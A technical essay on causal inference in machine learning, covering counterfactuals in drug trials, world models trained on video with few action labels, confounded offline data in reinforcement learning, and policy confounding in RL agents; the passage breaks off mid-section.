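The recovery rate in the treated group is the share who recover either way plus the share who recover only with the drug. In the untreated group, it is the share who recover either way plus the share who recover only without the drug. Both sums are 50 per cent in both populations. Mixtures of the two populations also fit, so the drug could save any share of patients from 0 to 50 per cent as long as it harmed an equal share. A larger trial would measure the two sums more precisely but could not separate their parts, because it would still record only one of each patient's two possible outcomes. For the same reason, a predictor trained on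 the trial data would have the same loss whichever population the patients came from.

The difference doesn't matter if doctors can only treat everyone or treat no one, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether to look for a test that predicts how each patient will respond. If the drug saves half of the patients and harms the other half, such a test would let doctors raise the recovery rate from 50 to 100 per cent, so looking for one would be well worth the money. If the drug affects nobody, the search would be a waste.

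When the two recovery rates differ, a trial does put limits on the answer. In the first hospital, 70 per cent recover with treatment and 55 per cent without, so the treatment must save at least 15 per cent of patients. It can save at most 45 per cent, since only 45 per cent would fail to recover without it. If the trial also records severity, one can calculate the limits for each level and average them. The treatment saves between 20 and 50 per cent of severe cases and between 10 and 20 per cent of mild ones, so between 15 and 35 per cent overall. Recording severity therefore narrows the range from 30 percentage points to 20.

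Some counterfactual averages can be calculated exactly by combining trial data with ordinary records. One example is how many of the patients whom doctors chose to treat would have recovered without treatment. In the trial, 55 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the ordinary records, doctors leave half of patients untreated, and 70 per cent of that half recover, which accounts for 35 of the 55 points. The other 20 points must come from the half whom doctors treat, so 40 per cent of them would have recovered without treatment. With treatment, 58 per cent recovered, a gain of 18 points. This is more than the average gain of 15 because the doctors mostly treat severe cases. The calculation needs both kinds of data and a label on each row. It gives only a group average, so it cannot identify which patients the treatment saved.

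Researchers disagree about whether there is any fact of the matter about an individual patient. Pearl quotes Dawid's objection from 2000 that nobody can observe counterfactual quantities or check assumptions about them, although conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Pearl replies that a scientist may use unobservable quantities as tools, as mathematicians use complex numbers to derive results about real ones, provided that the final result is testable. This defends counterfactuals well as steps in a calculation, but less well when the counterfactual is the final result, as it is for a patient who wants to know whether the drug cured her.

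An answer then has to come from knowledge of how the drug works. If pharmacologists can establish that the drug never prevents a recovery, the share of patients it saves is the difference between the two recovery rates, which is zero in the trial with equal rates and 15 per cent in the first hospital. The trial results are consistent with the drug never preventing a recovery, but they are equally consistent with it harming some patients.

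## Evidence from models trained on both kinds of data

Trials on patients or robots are slow and expensive, but video of people doing things is plentiful. Developers of world models therefore train them mostly on observational data, in this case video with no record of the actions behind it, and add a much smaller set of recordings that include the actions. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues still called the best use of such observational data an open question. Two models from 2025 show that relatively few hours of action data can be enough.

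### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that Meta trained in two stages. In the first stage, the network learned to predict hidden parts of the picture in more than a million hours of internet video. It predicted a compressed description of those parts instead of their exact pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every blade of grass. Assran and colleagues note that these predictions don't directly account for what a robot might do.

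They then kept this network fixed and trained a smaller one on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control, or about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. Given an image, the arm's position and a movement, the smaller network predicts the description of the next image.

The robot needs a photograph of the goal to carry out a task. A planner samples many movements, predicts the result of each, keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and samples again near them. After several rounds, the arm makes one movement, and the planner starts again from the new camera image. This works only if the predictions are right for movements the planner chooses, so success on a real robot is evidence about P(next image | do(movement)).

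Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate robot operators. Octo was trained first on more than a million recorded robot movements and then on the full collection from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
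| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box to a position | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo trained on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2 but did worse on every task except reaching. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the video, because Octo copies actions while V-JEPA 2 predicts their results and uses the predictions to plan. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, is a closer comparison because Assran and colleagues also trained it on the robot recordings and used it for planning. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos reached positions 80 per cent of the time but never picked up and placed an object. More observational video was not enough by itself, although Cosmos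 was also so slow, at four minutes per action, that its planner could consider only a tenth as many movements in each round as V-JEPA 2's.

The researchers also helped the system by hand. They supplied photographs of two intermediate steps for picking and placing, and they tried several camera positions before settling on one. They limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. The positivity condition applies here too, since a model has little basis for predicting the results of actions that the operators rarely took. In one plotted example, the movement that the planner scored highest was in the right direction but only about half the correct size. The robot can make up the difference because it plans again after every movement.

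### How many action labels a model needs

Experiments with the second model, Dreamer 4, measure more directly how much action data is needed. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of video of paid players playing Minecraft, recorded along with their mouse movements and key presses. They trained several versions of the model on all of the video but gave each one the players' actions for only part of it. Each version then predicted the next 16 frames of new recordings from the actions in them.

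The scores here use a scale where 0 is the accuracy of a model trained without actions and 100 is that of a model trained with all of them. A model trained with 10 hours of actions scored 53 on a measure of pixel error and 75 on a measure of visual structure. One trained with 100 hours, 4 per cent of the total, scored 85 and 100.

A short formula shows why so few labels can be enough:

P(next frame | now) = Σ P(action | now) × P(next frame | now, action)

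Suppose players at a certain spot in a game turn left half the time and right half the time. A model trained only on unlabelled video can learn what both views look like and that each has probability 1/2, but it can't learn which input produces which view. It can learn that from a few examples labelled with the players' inputs. Because the same input turns the view left everywhere in the game, the model doesn't have to relearn this for each forest or cave.

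Hafner and colleagues tested this by giving a model action labels only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. They also gave it unlabelled video of two other regions, one full of lava and red blocks and the other full of yellow blocks and black towers. The model scored 76 and 80 in those regions. It needed the unlabelled video, since an earlier model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions in the lava region.

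How much unlabelled data helps depends on which part of the problem is hard. In Minecraft, it is hard to predict what the world will look like from a new angle, and unlabelled video helps with that. In the hospital, the outcome is either recovery or no recovery, and the hard part is measuring how much the treatment changes the probability of recovery. Records that listed recoveries but not treatments would show that 64 per cent of patients get better under current practice, but it would still take close to 1,000 randomised patients to estimate the treatment's effect to within about 3 percentage points.

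Cell biology is probably closer to the hospital example than to video, which may help explain why the foundation models in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison did no better than simple methods. Data from ordinary cells include few examples of the changes an experimenter makes. A gene may be inactive along with hundreds of others because the cell is resting. A model can learn that pattern well and still be unable to predict what happens when someone switches off that one gene in a dividing cell. Video, by contrast, contains many examples of people pushing, lifting and dropping things, even if nobody has labelled the actions.

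### Testing the model with new actions

The scores for different amounts of labelling have a weakness as evidence about causes, because Hafner and colleagues measured them on further recordings of people playing in the usual way. Those recordings could not reveal confounding, just as new records from the same hospital could not. Hafner and colleagues also ran two tests in which someone other than the recorded players chose the actions.

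In one of these, a person played inside the model, which generated the game's images in response to mouse and keyboard input. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, Oasis. When the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would often fill in a large structure that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis modeling the game's mechanics poorly. It also resembles a confusion of seeing with setting. People who place a few blocks usually intend to place more, so a large structure is a good forecast of what recorded players will do next, but the forecast fails if the player stops placing blocks.

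In the other test, an agent practised inside Dreamer 4's predictions and then played the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 one-hour games and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. The Dreamer 4 agent also began as an imitation of the players, and practice inside the model improved it. Since practice moves an agent away from what the players did, the model must have correctly predicted the effects of at least some actions that they would not have chosen. But this agent used the action labels for all 2,541 hours, so its success doesn't show that 100 hours of labels would be enough for learning to act.

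An earlier version of Dreamer learned entirely from its own trials, without human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, though in a version of the game that made blocks easier to break. Dreamer's successor avoided those trials by starting from recordings of human players. Hafner and colleagues consider this important for robots, which can do damage while still learning.

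### What the recorded person knew

Action labels record what someone did, but not why. Under Schulte and Poupart's lemma, a model can treat recorded actions as interventions if it has access to everything that determined them. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) consider this assumption reasonable for people playing Atari games, who can hardly know anything about the machine beyond its pictures and sounds. They argue that it fails for driving. Human drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross, but the car's camera has a narrower view and captures the person only once they step into the road. A model trained on the recordings might learn that braking makes people appear, and a robot told to avoid collisions might then never brake.

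Minecraft is closer to Atari, but a player can remember an entire game, while Dreamer 4 works from the last 9.6 seconds. Suppose there is a village behind the player 10 per cent of the time. Players who remember a village behind them turn round 80 per cent of the time, and the others turn round 20 per cent of the time. In every 100 cases, players would turn round 26 times and find a village in 8 of those 26. The model would learn that turning round reveals a village 31 per cent of the time, but an agent that turned at random would find one 10 per cent of the time.

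In robotics, the operator may see things that the camera doesn't record. In an example from *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), a competent demonstrator makes an unstable robot take a step exactly as large as a random disturbance. If the learner has no record of the disturbance, steps of every size seem to work equally well, although success depends on the step matching the disturbance. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) call the usual ways of learning a model from such records "fundamentally inconsistent", because the resulting models don't correspond to the effects of actions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct for the missing information with proxies, which are recorded variables that partly reflect it.

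Hafner and colleagues took precautions against two errors. Their agent receives a description of its current task, such as mining iron, but they prevented this description from influencing the predicted images. Otherwise the model could have learned that iron tends to appear when the task is to mine it. They also trained the image predictions on randomly chosen stretches of play and used the clips that led to success only for learning behaviour, because a model trained mostly on successes would overestimate what actions achieve. Neither precaution corrects for what a player remembers from several minutes earlier.

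This kind of confounding probably matters less for V-JEPA 2's short movements, since the arm's position and the action explain most of where the arm goes next. It could matter more for grasping, because an operator closes the gripper when it looks well placed, and a single camera may not show whether it is.

### Inferring actions from video

Most internet video has no action labels, but a model can estimate them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes a forward model, which predicts the result of an action, from an inverse model, which infers the action that caused a change. OpenAI used an inverse model to build its Minecraft agent, VPT. It trained the inverse model on recordings of the paid players, used it to label 270,000 hours of YouTube video, and trained an agent to imitate the actions in the labelled video.

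In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, VPT made sticks, an early step towards a diamond, in 53 per cent of games. A newer imitation agent trained only on the paid players' own actions did better with about a hundredth of the data. The newer agent also had a better design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using real rather than inferred labels, but it shows that a very large number of inferred labels didn't guarantee success.

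Inferring an action from its result can also bias the forward model. Suppose people in a set of videos push a stiff door 100 times and it opens 60 times. If the push is hard to see, the labeller may mark the 60 openings as pushes and the 40 failures as no action. A forward model trained on those labels will predict that pushing always opens the door. V-JEPA 2's recordings could have a mild form of this problem, because Assran and colleagues calculated each action from the arm's measured change in position. If an operator pushed the arm against a table and it didn't move, the recorded action would be no movement.

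Some models infer actions without any labels by compressing the change between two frames into a short code and treating that code as the action. This works well when the agent causes most of what changes on the screen, but otherwise the code can record other movement instead. For example, a video might show a robot arm moving left or right, which changes 2 per cent of the pixels, while a sign behind it flashes on and off, which changes 20 per cent. If the code has room for only one yes-or-no fact, the model makes smaller pixel errors by recording the state of the sign. A planner that used this code as an action would be choosing whether the sign lights up, which the robot can't control. A small set of real action labels can prevent this by showing which changes go with the robot's commands.

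However, labels cannot remove the confounding. Zhu points out that one joint model of actions and future observations could provide the rule for acting, the forward model and the inverse model, since each is a conditional probability that can be derived from it. But that forward model predicts what follows when the recorded person acts, which may differ from what follows when a robot acts.

### Combining confounded records with an agent's own trials

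Gasse and colleagues propose a way to use such records safely once the learner can also act for itself. Their example is a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60 per cent of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, because it works 60 per cent of the time and B works only 40 per cent of the time.

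Suppose this person doesn't know how the door works but has watched someone with normal vision, who pressed A on 90 per cent of red lights and 40 per cent of green ones. Of all the recorded cases, A opened the door in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent and failed in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. B opened it in 24 per cent and failed in 6 per cent. So A worked 54 times out of 70, or 77 per cent, and B worked 24 times out of 30, or 80 per cent. A model that treated these rates as the effects of pressing each button would choose B, which is the wrong button.

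As with the Manski bounds for the hospital, the records still limit the true success rate of A to between 54 and 84 per cent, and that of B to between 24 and 94. Suppose the colour-blind person then presses each button ten times and, by bad luck, each opens the door five times. The trials alone would leave the choice tied, but the records rule out 50 per cent for A. The estimate for A therefore rises to 54 per cent while B's stays at 50, which makes A the better choice. Such bad luck is fairly common. With ten presses of each button, A opens the door more often than B only 76 per cent of the time, equally often 12 per cent of the time, and less often the rest of the time.

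Gasse and colleagues' method makes this kind of correction without calculating the bounds. It fits one model to both sets of data, with a hidden variable z standing for whatever the observed person could see:

P(button, door | source) = Σ P(z) × P(button | z, source) × P(door | z, button)

The source label shows whether each row came from the observed expert or from the learner's own trials. The model may use a different rule for choosing buttons in each source, but in the learner's trials the choice cannot depend on z. The other two factors must be the same for both sources, because the light and the door work the same way whoever presses the button. A hidden variable that explains the expert's successes therefore also affects what the model predicts for the learner. Without the source label, the expert's skill would bias the estimates, as the doctors' choices did in the hospital's mixed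 records.

They tested the method on the door and on a standard problem with a tiger behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen for a roar, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After one roar, opening the door that seems safe still loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). After two roars from the same side, it gains about 6.7. An expert who knows where the tiger is doesn't need to listen, so the expert's records can make opening doors look much safer than it is for the agent.

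In each problem, the learner had 512 records of a good but imperfect expert and a varying number of its own random trials. Gasse and colleagues compared the hidden-variable model with one that used only the learner's trials and one that treated all the data as if it came from the learner. The hidden-variable model came close to the truth with the fewest trials in both problems. They showed the improvement as learning curves, without a single figure for the number of trials saved. *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, reported that adding confounded records without the correction made learning from trials less efficient.

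The correction did not always help. When the observed agent in the tiger problem acted at random, its records were unconfounded, and pooling all the data gave the fastest learning. The hidden-variable model was slower with few trials, probably because it had to rule out a confounder that didn't exist. When the observed agent was very bad and never opened the treasure's door, the pooled data made the learner so cautious that it mostly listened. This happened to score better at first than the hidden-variable model's riskier behaviour.

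The method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer only if the hidden variable has at least as many possible values as the environment has states. Gasse and colleagues used 32 values, which is more than enough for a problem with two doors and a tiger but far fewer than the possible states of a kitchen. They hoped that progress in hidden-variable models would make larger problems manageable. Another approach first calculates the bounds from the records and then uses them to guide the learner's trials. Gasse and colleagues object that this approach ignores the uncertainty in the bounds when records are few. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general problem causal offline-to-online learning. They treat it as a separate branch of reinforcement learning, in which an agent prepares from someone else's records and then refines its policy by experiment.

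## Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn causes

In the door experiment, the learner's trials were free of confounding because it pressed the buttons at random. A reinforcement-learning agent usually acts at random only at the start of training. Later it looks at the situation and picks the action that has worked best there, much as the first hospital's doctors looked at a patient before choosing a treatment. Its experience could therefore be as misleading as their records. Gupta and colleagues nonetheless call reinforcement-learning models inherently causal, and a good argument supports them.

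### Why an agent's own trials are not confounded

Schulte and Poupart argue that the conditional probabilities a reinforcement-learning agent learns are also the effects of its actions. A reward comes after the action, so it cannot have caused the action, and an association between the two can mislead only if something hidden influenced both. But the agent's policy computes each action from the agent's observations, and the agent still has those observations when it learns. Whatever influenced its choice is therefore available to the learner, and the conclusion follows from the lemma about recorded causes.

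The first hospital's records were misleading because treatment was a sign of severe illness, and the records left out severity. An agent that chooses its actions from its observations alone doesn't have this problem, because its actions add no information to those observations. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes standard reinforcement learning as relying on associations instead of causes. This is true of such an agent but harmless, because the association between an action and its reward equals the action's effect.

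In the hockey example, a player shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal, so a coach who sees a shot can infer that the player is healthy. The player already knows this. The player is uncertain only about the goalie's condition, and learns nothing about it by choosing to shoot.

| Learner | What the learner knows | Chance of a goal if the player chooses to shoot | Chance of a goal if someone orders the shot |
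|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Close to the goal and healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coach | Close to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 |

(One formula in the preprint omits the player's health from the conditions for scoring, but its text and results require it.)

The coach's mistake carries over into plans with several steps. Suppose the coach considers telling any player near the goal to shoot half the time and pass otherwise. A shot ends the attack, and a pass keeps it going half the time. If V is the chance that the attack ends in a goal, the coach's figures give

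V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/3

With the correct figure for an ordered shot,

V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/6

Equations like these, which define the value of a situation in terms of the situations that may follow, are called Bellman equations. Many reinforcement-learning methods rely on them. Schulte and Poupart prove that the observational and interventional versions have the same solution for any learner that can see the causes of the recorded actions.

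This need not conflict with Woodward's conditions for an intervention. His experimenter, who reads the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match, would find that storms follow low settings. But an agent in the experimenter's position also has the pressure readings. If it has tried different settings at the same pressure and compares only hours with that pressure, it will find that the needle makes no difference to the weather. Agents get this variety by exploring. In one common scheme, an agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. Neither the random actions nor the policy's actions depend on anything hidden from the agent, so exploring does not bring confounding back.

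### Learning from other records

The argument depends on what the learner can observe, so it also covers some data from other agents. The central condition in the published version of *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) is that the learner can carry out the behaviour policy itself, which requires every observation that the policy used. For example, a coach who can't tell who is healthy can't apply the player's rule, "shoot when healthy and close".

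| Source of the data | Example | Do observed rates equal effects? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current trials | A program learning a video game by playing it | Yes |
| A store of the agent's own earlier trials | The same program retraining on its old games | Yes |
| Another agent's records, with everything visible to both | Human games of Go | Yes |
| Another agent's records, with some of its observations missing | Drone footage of traffic that doesn't show tail lights | Not in general |

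Trials from earlier versions of a program are still usable because those versions had the same kinds of observation, even if they chose their actions by different rules. Go is an example of the third case because both players can see the whole board. The program AlphaGo first learned from the games of human masters. In the traffic example, human drivers brake when the tail lights ahead come on. A learner given only the positions and speeds of the cars does not observe the tail lights, which affect both braking and the risk of a collision.

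A predictive model of Go counts as causal when it predicts the next position on the board, but not when it predicts how often a move leads to victory. If strong players favour a certain opening move, games that begin with it will produce more wins even if the move is no better than any other, because those players also play the rest of the game well. The board doesn't show how good the players are. A learner can avoid this mistake by predicting one move at a time and using Bellman equations to work out where its own policy would lead. The same problem arises with an agent's old trials, since an early version may have made a good move and then lost because it played badly afterwards.

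Offline learning is not always confounded, although Gupta and colleagues treat it as having the same problem as traditional causal modelling. For example, a company can train a new robot on an older robot's logs without confounding if both robots have the same sensors and the logs contain everything the older robot's policy used.

### "What if?" and hindsight

Schulte and Poupart show that an agent can answer "What if I had acted differently?" from its own experience if it doesn't yet know the outcome of its action, but generally not once it does. For example, a player can answer "What if I had shot?" just after passing, but generally not "What if I had passed?" after seeing the shot miss.

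Suppose a healthy player near the goal passes, perhaps to try something new. The player learns nothing about the goalie from passing, so the chance that a shot would have scored is still 1/2. The coach, however, must conclude in this example that a player who is close but doesn't shoot is injured, and that a shot would have had no chance. The coach therefore needs three probabilities of scoring for a player close to the goal: 1/2 after seeing a shot, 1/4 when ordering one, and 0 for a shot that the player chose not to take. For the healthy player, all three are 1/2.

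A healthy player near the goal misses only when the goalie is also healthy, so the player who missed can infer that the goalie is healthy. If the player had passed, the team would have kept the ball half the time, and the player would then have shot at the same goalie and missed again. The chance of a goal after passing would therefore have been 0. But in the player's experience, passes from this position lead to goals a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2), because that average includes attacks on unwell goalies.

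To get from 1/4 to 0, the player has to know why the shot failed. Suppose instead that all goalies are equally fit and a new coin toss decides each shot. Half of the shots would still score, and a quarter of the passes would still lead to goals. If every attack is against a different goalie, the player's records would look the same under both explanations, because a shot ends the attack and nobody sees a second shot at the same goalie. But if coin tosses decide the shots, passing instead of taking the failed shot would have given a 1/4 chance of a goal. As with the drug trial, experience of both actions is consistent with more than one answer about a particular case.

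Hindsight may help an agent learn faster, though the agent doesn't need it to choose its next action. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments by Sun and colleagues (2024), who used a causal model to work out what would have happened in recorded situations if the agent had acted differently. A model of ordinary conditional probabilities could not have produced these imagined outcomes, and adding them to the training data sped up learning.

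### An agent that doesn't know its own reasons

Schulte and Poupart's argument assumes that an agent knows what caused its actions. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe an imaginary casino whose gamblers lack this knowledge. The gamblers face a bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payout rates. The casino has two machines and has noticed a habit that its customers are unaware of. Sober gamblers prefer machine 1 when the lights aren't blinking and machine 2 when they are, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. The machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and set their payouts accordingly. The table shows the four combinations of sober or drunk gamblers and blinking or steady lights, which are equally common.

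| Situation | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler is inclined to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights not blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights not blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time on either machine, the average of 10 and 20, although the law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. When inspectors assign randomly chosen players to random machines, each machine pays out 30 per cent of the time, the average of its column, so the casino passes.

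Neither figure favours either machine. But a gambler who always plays the machine they are not drawn to wins 45 per cent of the time. Someone drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with them blinking, and machine 2 pays out 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Someone drawn to machine 2 is in one of the other two situations, where machine 1 pays out at those same rates. The gambler's inclination therefore provides information about the hidden situation.

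Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays with several learning algorithms. They measured regret, the winnings lost compared with a player who knows the situation and always picks the better machine. A standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, had an average regret of 150, as expected from winning 30 per cent of the 1,000 plays instead of 45 per cent. When the same algorithm also received the gambler's inclination as input, its regret was only 11. A third version also started with the win rates of gamblers who had followed their inclinations, and its regret was 0.9.

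In a second casino, the observational and experimental data favoured different machines. Gamblers who followed their inclinations won 40 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 15 per cent on machine 2, but with random assignment machine 2 was slightly better, at 37.5 per cent against 35 per cent for machine 1. Gamblers who went against their inclinations again won 45 per cent of the time, more than they would have won by playing either machine every time. The regrets of the three algorithms were 84, 13 and 5.

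A gambler who learned only from their own choices would conclude that each machine pays 15 per cent, although it would pay 30 per cent if a coin flip chose the machine. This is an exception to the claim that an agent's own experience is unconfounded. The standard algorithm correctly estimates the effect as 30 per cent for a player about whom it knows nothing else, but it does badly because it lacks a useful input. Once it has that input, ordinary learning from conditional probabilities removes more than 90 per cent of the regret in the first casino. Schulte and Poupart's argument would predict this, since the algorithm then bases its choices on things it can observe.

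Bareinboim and colleagues instead describe the improvement in counterfactual terms. Their rule picks the action with the highest expected reward given what the agent was about to do, E(Y_a | X = x), where x is the intended action and a the final one. This quantity is counterfactual when a and x differ. They also warn against treating the intended action as just another input, because deciding which variables are safe to include requires knowledge of how the data arose. Their 2024 introduction uses ordinary reinforcement learning as its example of Pearl's second level, but treats policies that take account of the agent's own intentions as a separate part of causal reinforcement learning.

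An experiment can measure this quantity directly by stopping the agent just before it acts, recording its intention and then assigning an action at random. In the first hospital, each doctor could write down their preferred treatment before tossing the coin. Among patients they wanted to treat, 58 per cent would recover with treatment and 40 per cent without it. Among the others, 82 per cent would recover with treatment and 70 per cent without. The 40 per cent matches the figure calculated earlier from two sets of records. Knowing the doctor's intention wouldn't change the decision here, because treatment helps both groups. It would matter for the drug that helps only naturally resistant patients. Doctors relying on a trial alone would abandon that drug, although they were giving it mostly to the people it helped.

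Schulte and Poupart reply that the casino example has little bearing on computer programs. People may not know what influences them, but a program's interface defines its inputs, and these are the only possible causes of its outputs. This argument is convincing for a single program that learns from its own complete records, but less so when the recorded action comes from several parts that don't share information.

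Suppose a robot's battery is low 20 per cent of the time. The motor controller slows the arm in 90 per cent of movements when the battery is low and 10 per cent when it is full, but the learning program receives no data on the battery level. A low battery also weakens the grip, so the robot drops 30 per cent of objects instead of 5 per cent, whatever the arm's speed. Overall, it would drop 22 per cent of objects in slow movements and 6 per cent in fast ones. A program that recorded the arm's actual speed would wrongly attribute the extra drops to slow movement. If it instead recorded the speed it requested, and chose that speed without any information about the battery, its data would be unconfounded and would give a correct estimate of the effect of requesting a speed, just as the hospital's coin toss did for assigning tablets.

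### Habits that an agent creates for itself

An agent may observe everything it needs and still learn to ignore some of it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two coloured goals at the far end is correct. It receives +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees the signal only once, but it can remember earlier observations.

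A trained agent typically takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its position then shows which goal is correct, so its neural network can discard the signal without losing reward. After training, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that pushes the agent from one path to the other. The agent can no longer identify the correct goal because it had stopped using the signal, though it had observed the signal and had enough memory to keep it.

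They call this policy confounding and define it with Pearl's notation. A network's summary of the situation, Φ, is confounded if

R(Φ, a) ≠ R(do(Φ), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in predictions of the next situation. The left side is the reward for action a when the agent's own policy has led to Φ. The right side is the reward when something else has set the features in Φ, whatever the values of the features the network ignores. In the maze, arriving at the green goal always brings a reward of 1 under the trained policy, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone put the agent there without regard to the signal, it would sometimes lose 1 instead. If both colours are equally common, the average would be 0. The signal influences both the agent's position and the value of each goal, but it influences position only because of the policy.

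The other two test environments are just as simple. In Key2Door, the agent must pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Because it always starts near the key, it can learn that being close to the door means having the key. The test starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of seven columns and two rows, and it always observes both its column and its row. Since its best route never uses the bottom row, it can learn to ignore which row it is in, and it fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom one. Policy confounding can therefore occur even when nothing is hidden from the agent and it doesn't need to remember anything.

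Suau and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, in each environment and averaged the results over ten runs. PPO learns only from recent trials of its current policy. Its test scores rose at first, then fell as it settled on one route, while its scores in the original environment stayed high. DQN also learns from stored older trials, and kept performing optimally in both the original and test environments long after it had found the best policy.

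The original environments already allowed all the situations in these tests. An agent wandering at random through the maze would often have crossed from one path to the other, so novelty alone does not explain the failure. The agent produced the correlation itself by repeating its preferred route, whereas in some other work on how agents learn the wrong goal, researchers planted a misleading clue. A program that stored every situation separately in a table would not have this problem, because it could not merge situations that differ only in the signal. Neural networks do merge situations, which is one reason they can handle problems too large for a table.

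Suau and colleagues don't claim to know how common policy confounding is in realistic environments, though they cite earlier studies in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous sequence of actions. These cues can all indicate how far an agent has got through a familiar routine, but they may mean something else when the routine changes.

### Effects of actions and causes of reward

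The failures in the maze are consistent with Schulte and Poupart's result. At the end of the upper path, the trained agent expects a reward of 1 for going to the green goal. This is correct whenever the agent got there in its usual way, and the reward would still be 1 if someone else then chose that action for it. The prediction fails when the ice changes the agent's position, which is a different intervention from changing its action.

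If an agent learns from its own trials, knows what its policy acted on and has tried each action, we have reason to think it correctly estimates the effects of its actions in the situations it usually meets. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the features it uses to recognise a good situation cause reward. Learning from its own trials doesn't support that second claim, and the trained agent in the maze is a counterexample to it.

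The same distinction applies to a program that recommends news articles. Suppose readers click on 10 per cent of the celebrity stories they are shown and 4 per cent of other stories, whatever the headline. Editors put 90 per cent of their sensational headlines and 10 per cent of their plain ones on celebrity stories. A program that has access only to the headlines and tries both kinds at random will record clicks on 9.4 per cent of the articles it shows with sensational headlines and 4.6 per cent of those with plain ones. It has correctly measured the effect of its own action, choosing which articles to show.

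If an editor responded to these figures by writing a clickbait headline for every article, the headlines would not gain any clicks, because readers in this example respond to the subject and not the headline. The program could also no longer pick out celebrity stories by their headlines, so its click rate would fall from 9.4 per cent to the overall average of 7 per cent.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, allow for both claims. They say that agents can "sometimes directly estimate the causal effect for policy-specified interventions" but are prone to spurious correlations, especially in offline learning or when they can't observe everything. By the least demanding of the three standards, the agent in the maze is causal for its own actions along its usual routes. Gupta and colleagues want a robot's model to predict the results of all possible actions, which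 requires the agent to be right also in situations its policy wouldn't have led it to.

### Ways to prevent bad habits

The simplest remedies give the agent a wider range of experience. DQN avoided policy confounding in the maze when its store held the last 100,000 experiences. When the store held only 10,000, it soon lost the older, more varied ones, and DQN's performance on the ice declined. Continued exploration also helped. Even with the small store, DQN coped with the ice when it took a random action 10 per cent of the time, and PPO coped when random actions replaced 20 per cent of its choices.

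Random actions did not always solve the problem, and they failed in Key2Door. This may be because mistakes that cancel out within a few steps rarely leave the agent near the door without the key, which is the situation that matters. In a version of the corridor in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), even an agent that takes the wrong step 20 per cent of the time has the key on 99.7 per cent of its visits to a cell near the door. Exploration can also be dangerous for a real machine, and too much of it may change which policy is best. For example, an agent that often takes wrong steps should keep well away from a cliff edge, even if the shortest path runs along it.

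Suau argues that updating the policy with an action's advantage, a common technical choice, also reduces the problem. Many algorithms make an action more or less likely after each trial by an amount proportional to some weight. This weight can be the action's value Q, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, or its advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the average value of the situation as the network represents it. With unlimited data, both weights would push the policy in the same direction, but agents learn from limited batches of trials, where the choice can matter.

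The table shows the weights for stepping right, towards the door, when the network sees only that the agent is near it.

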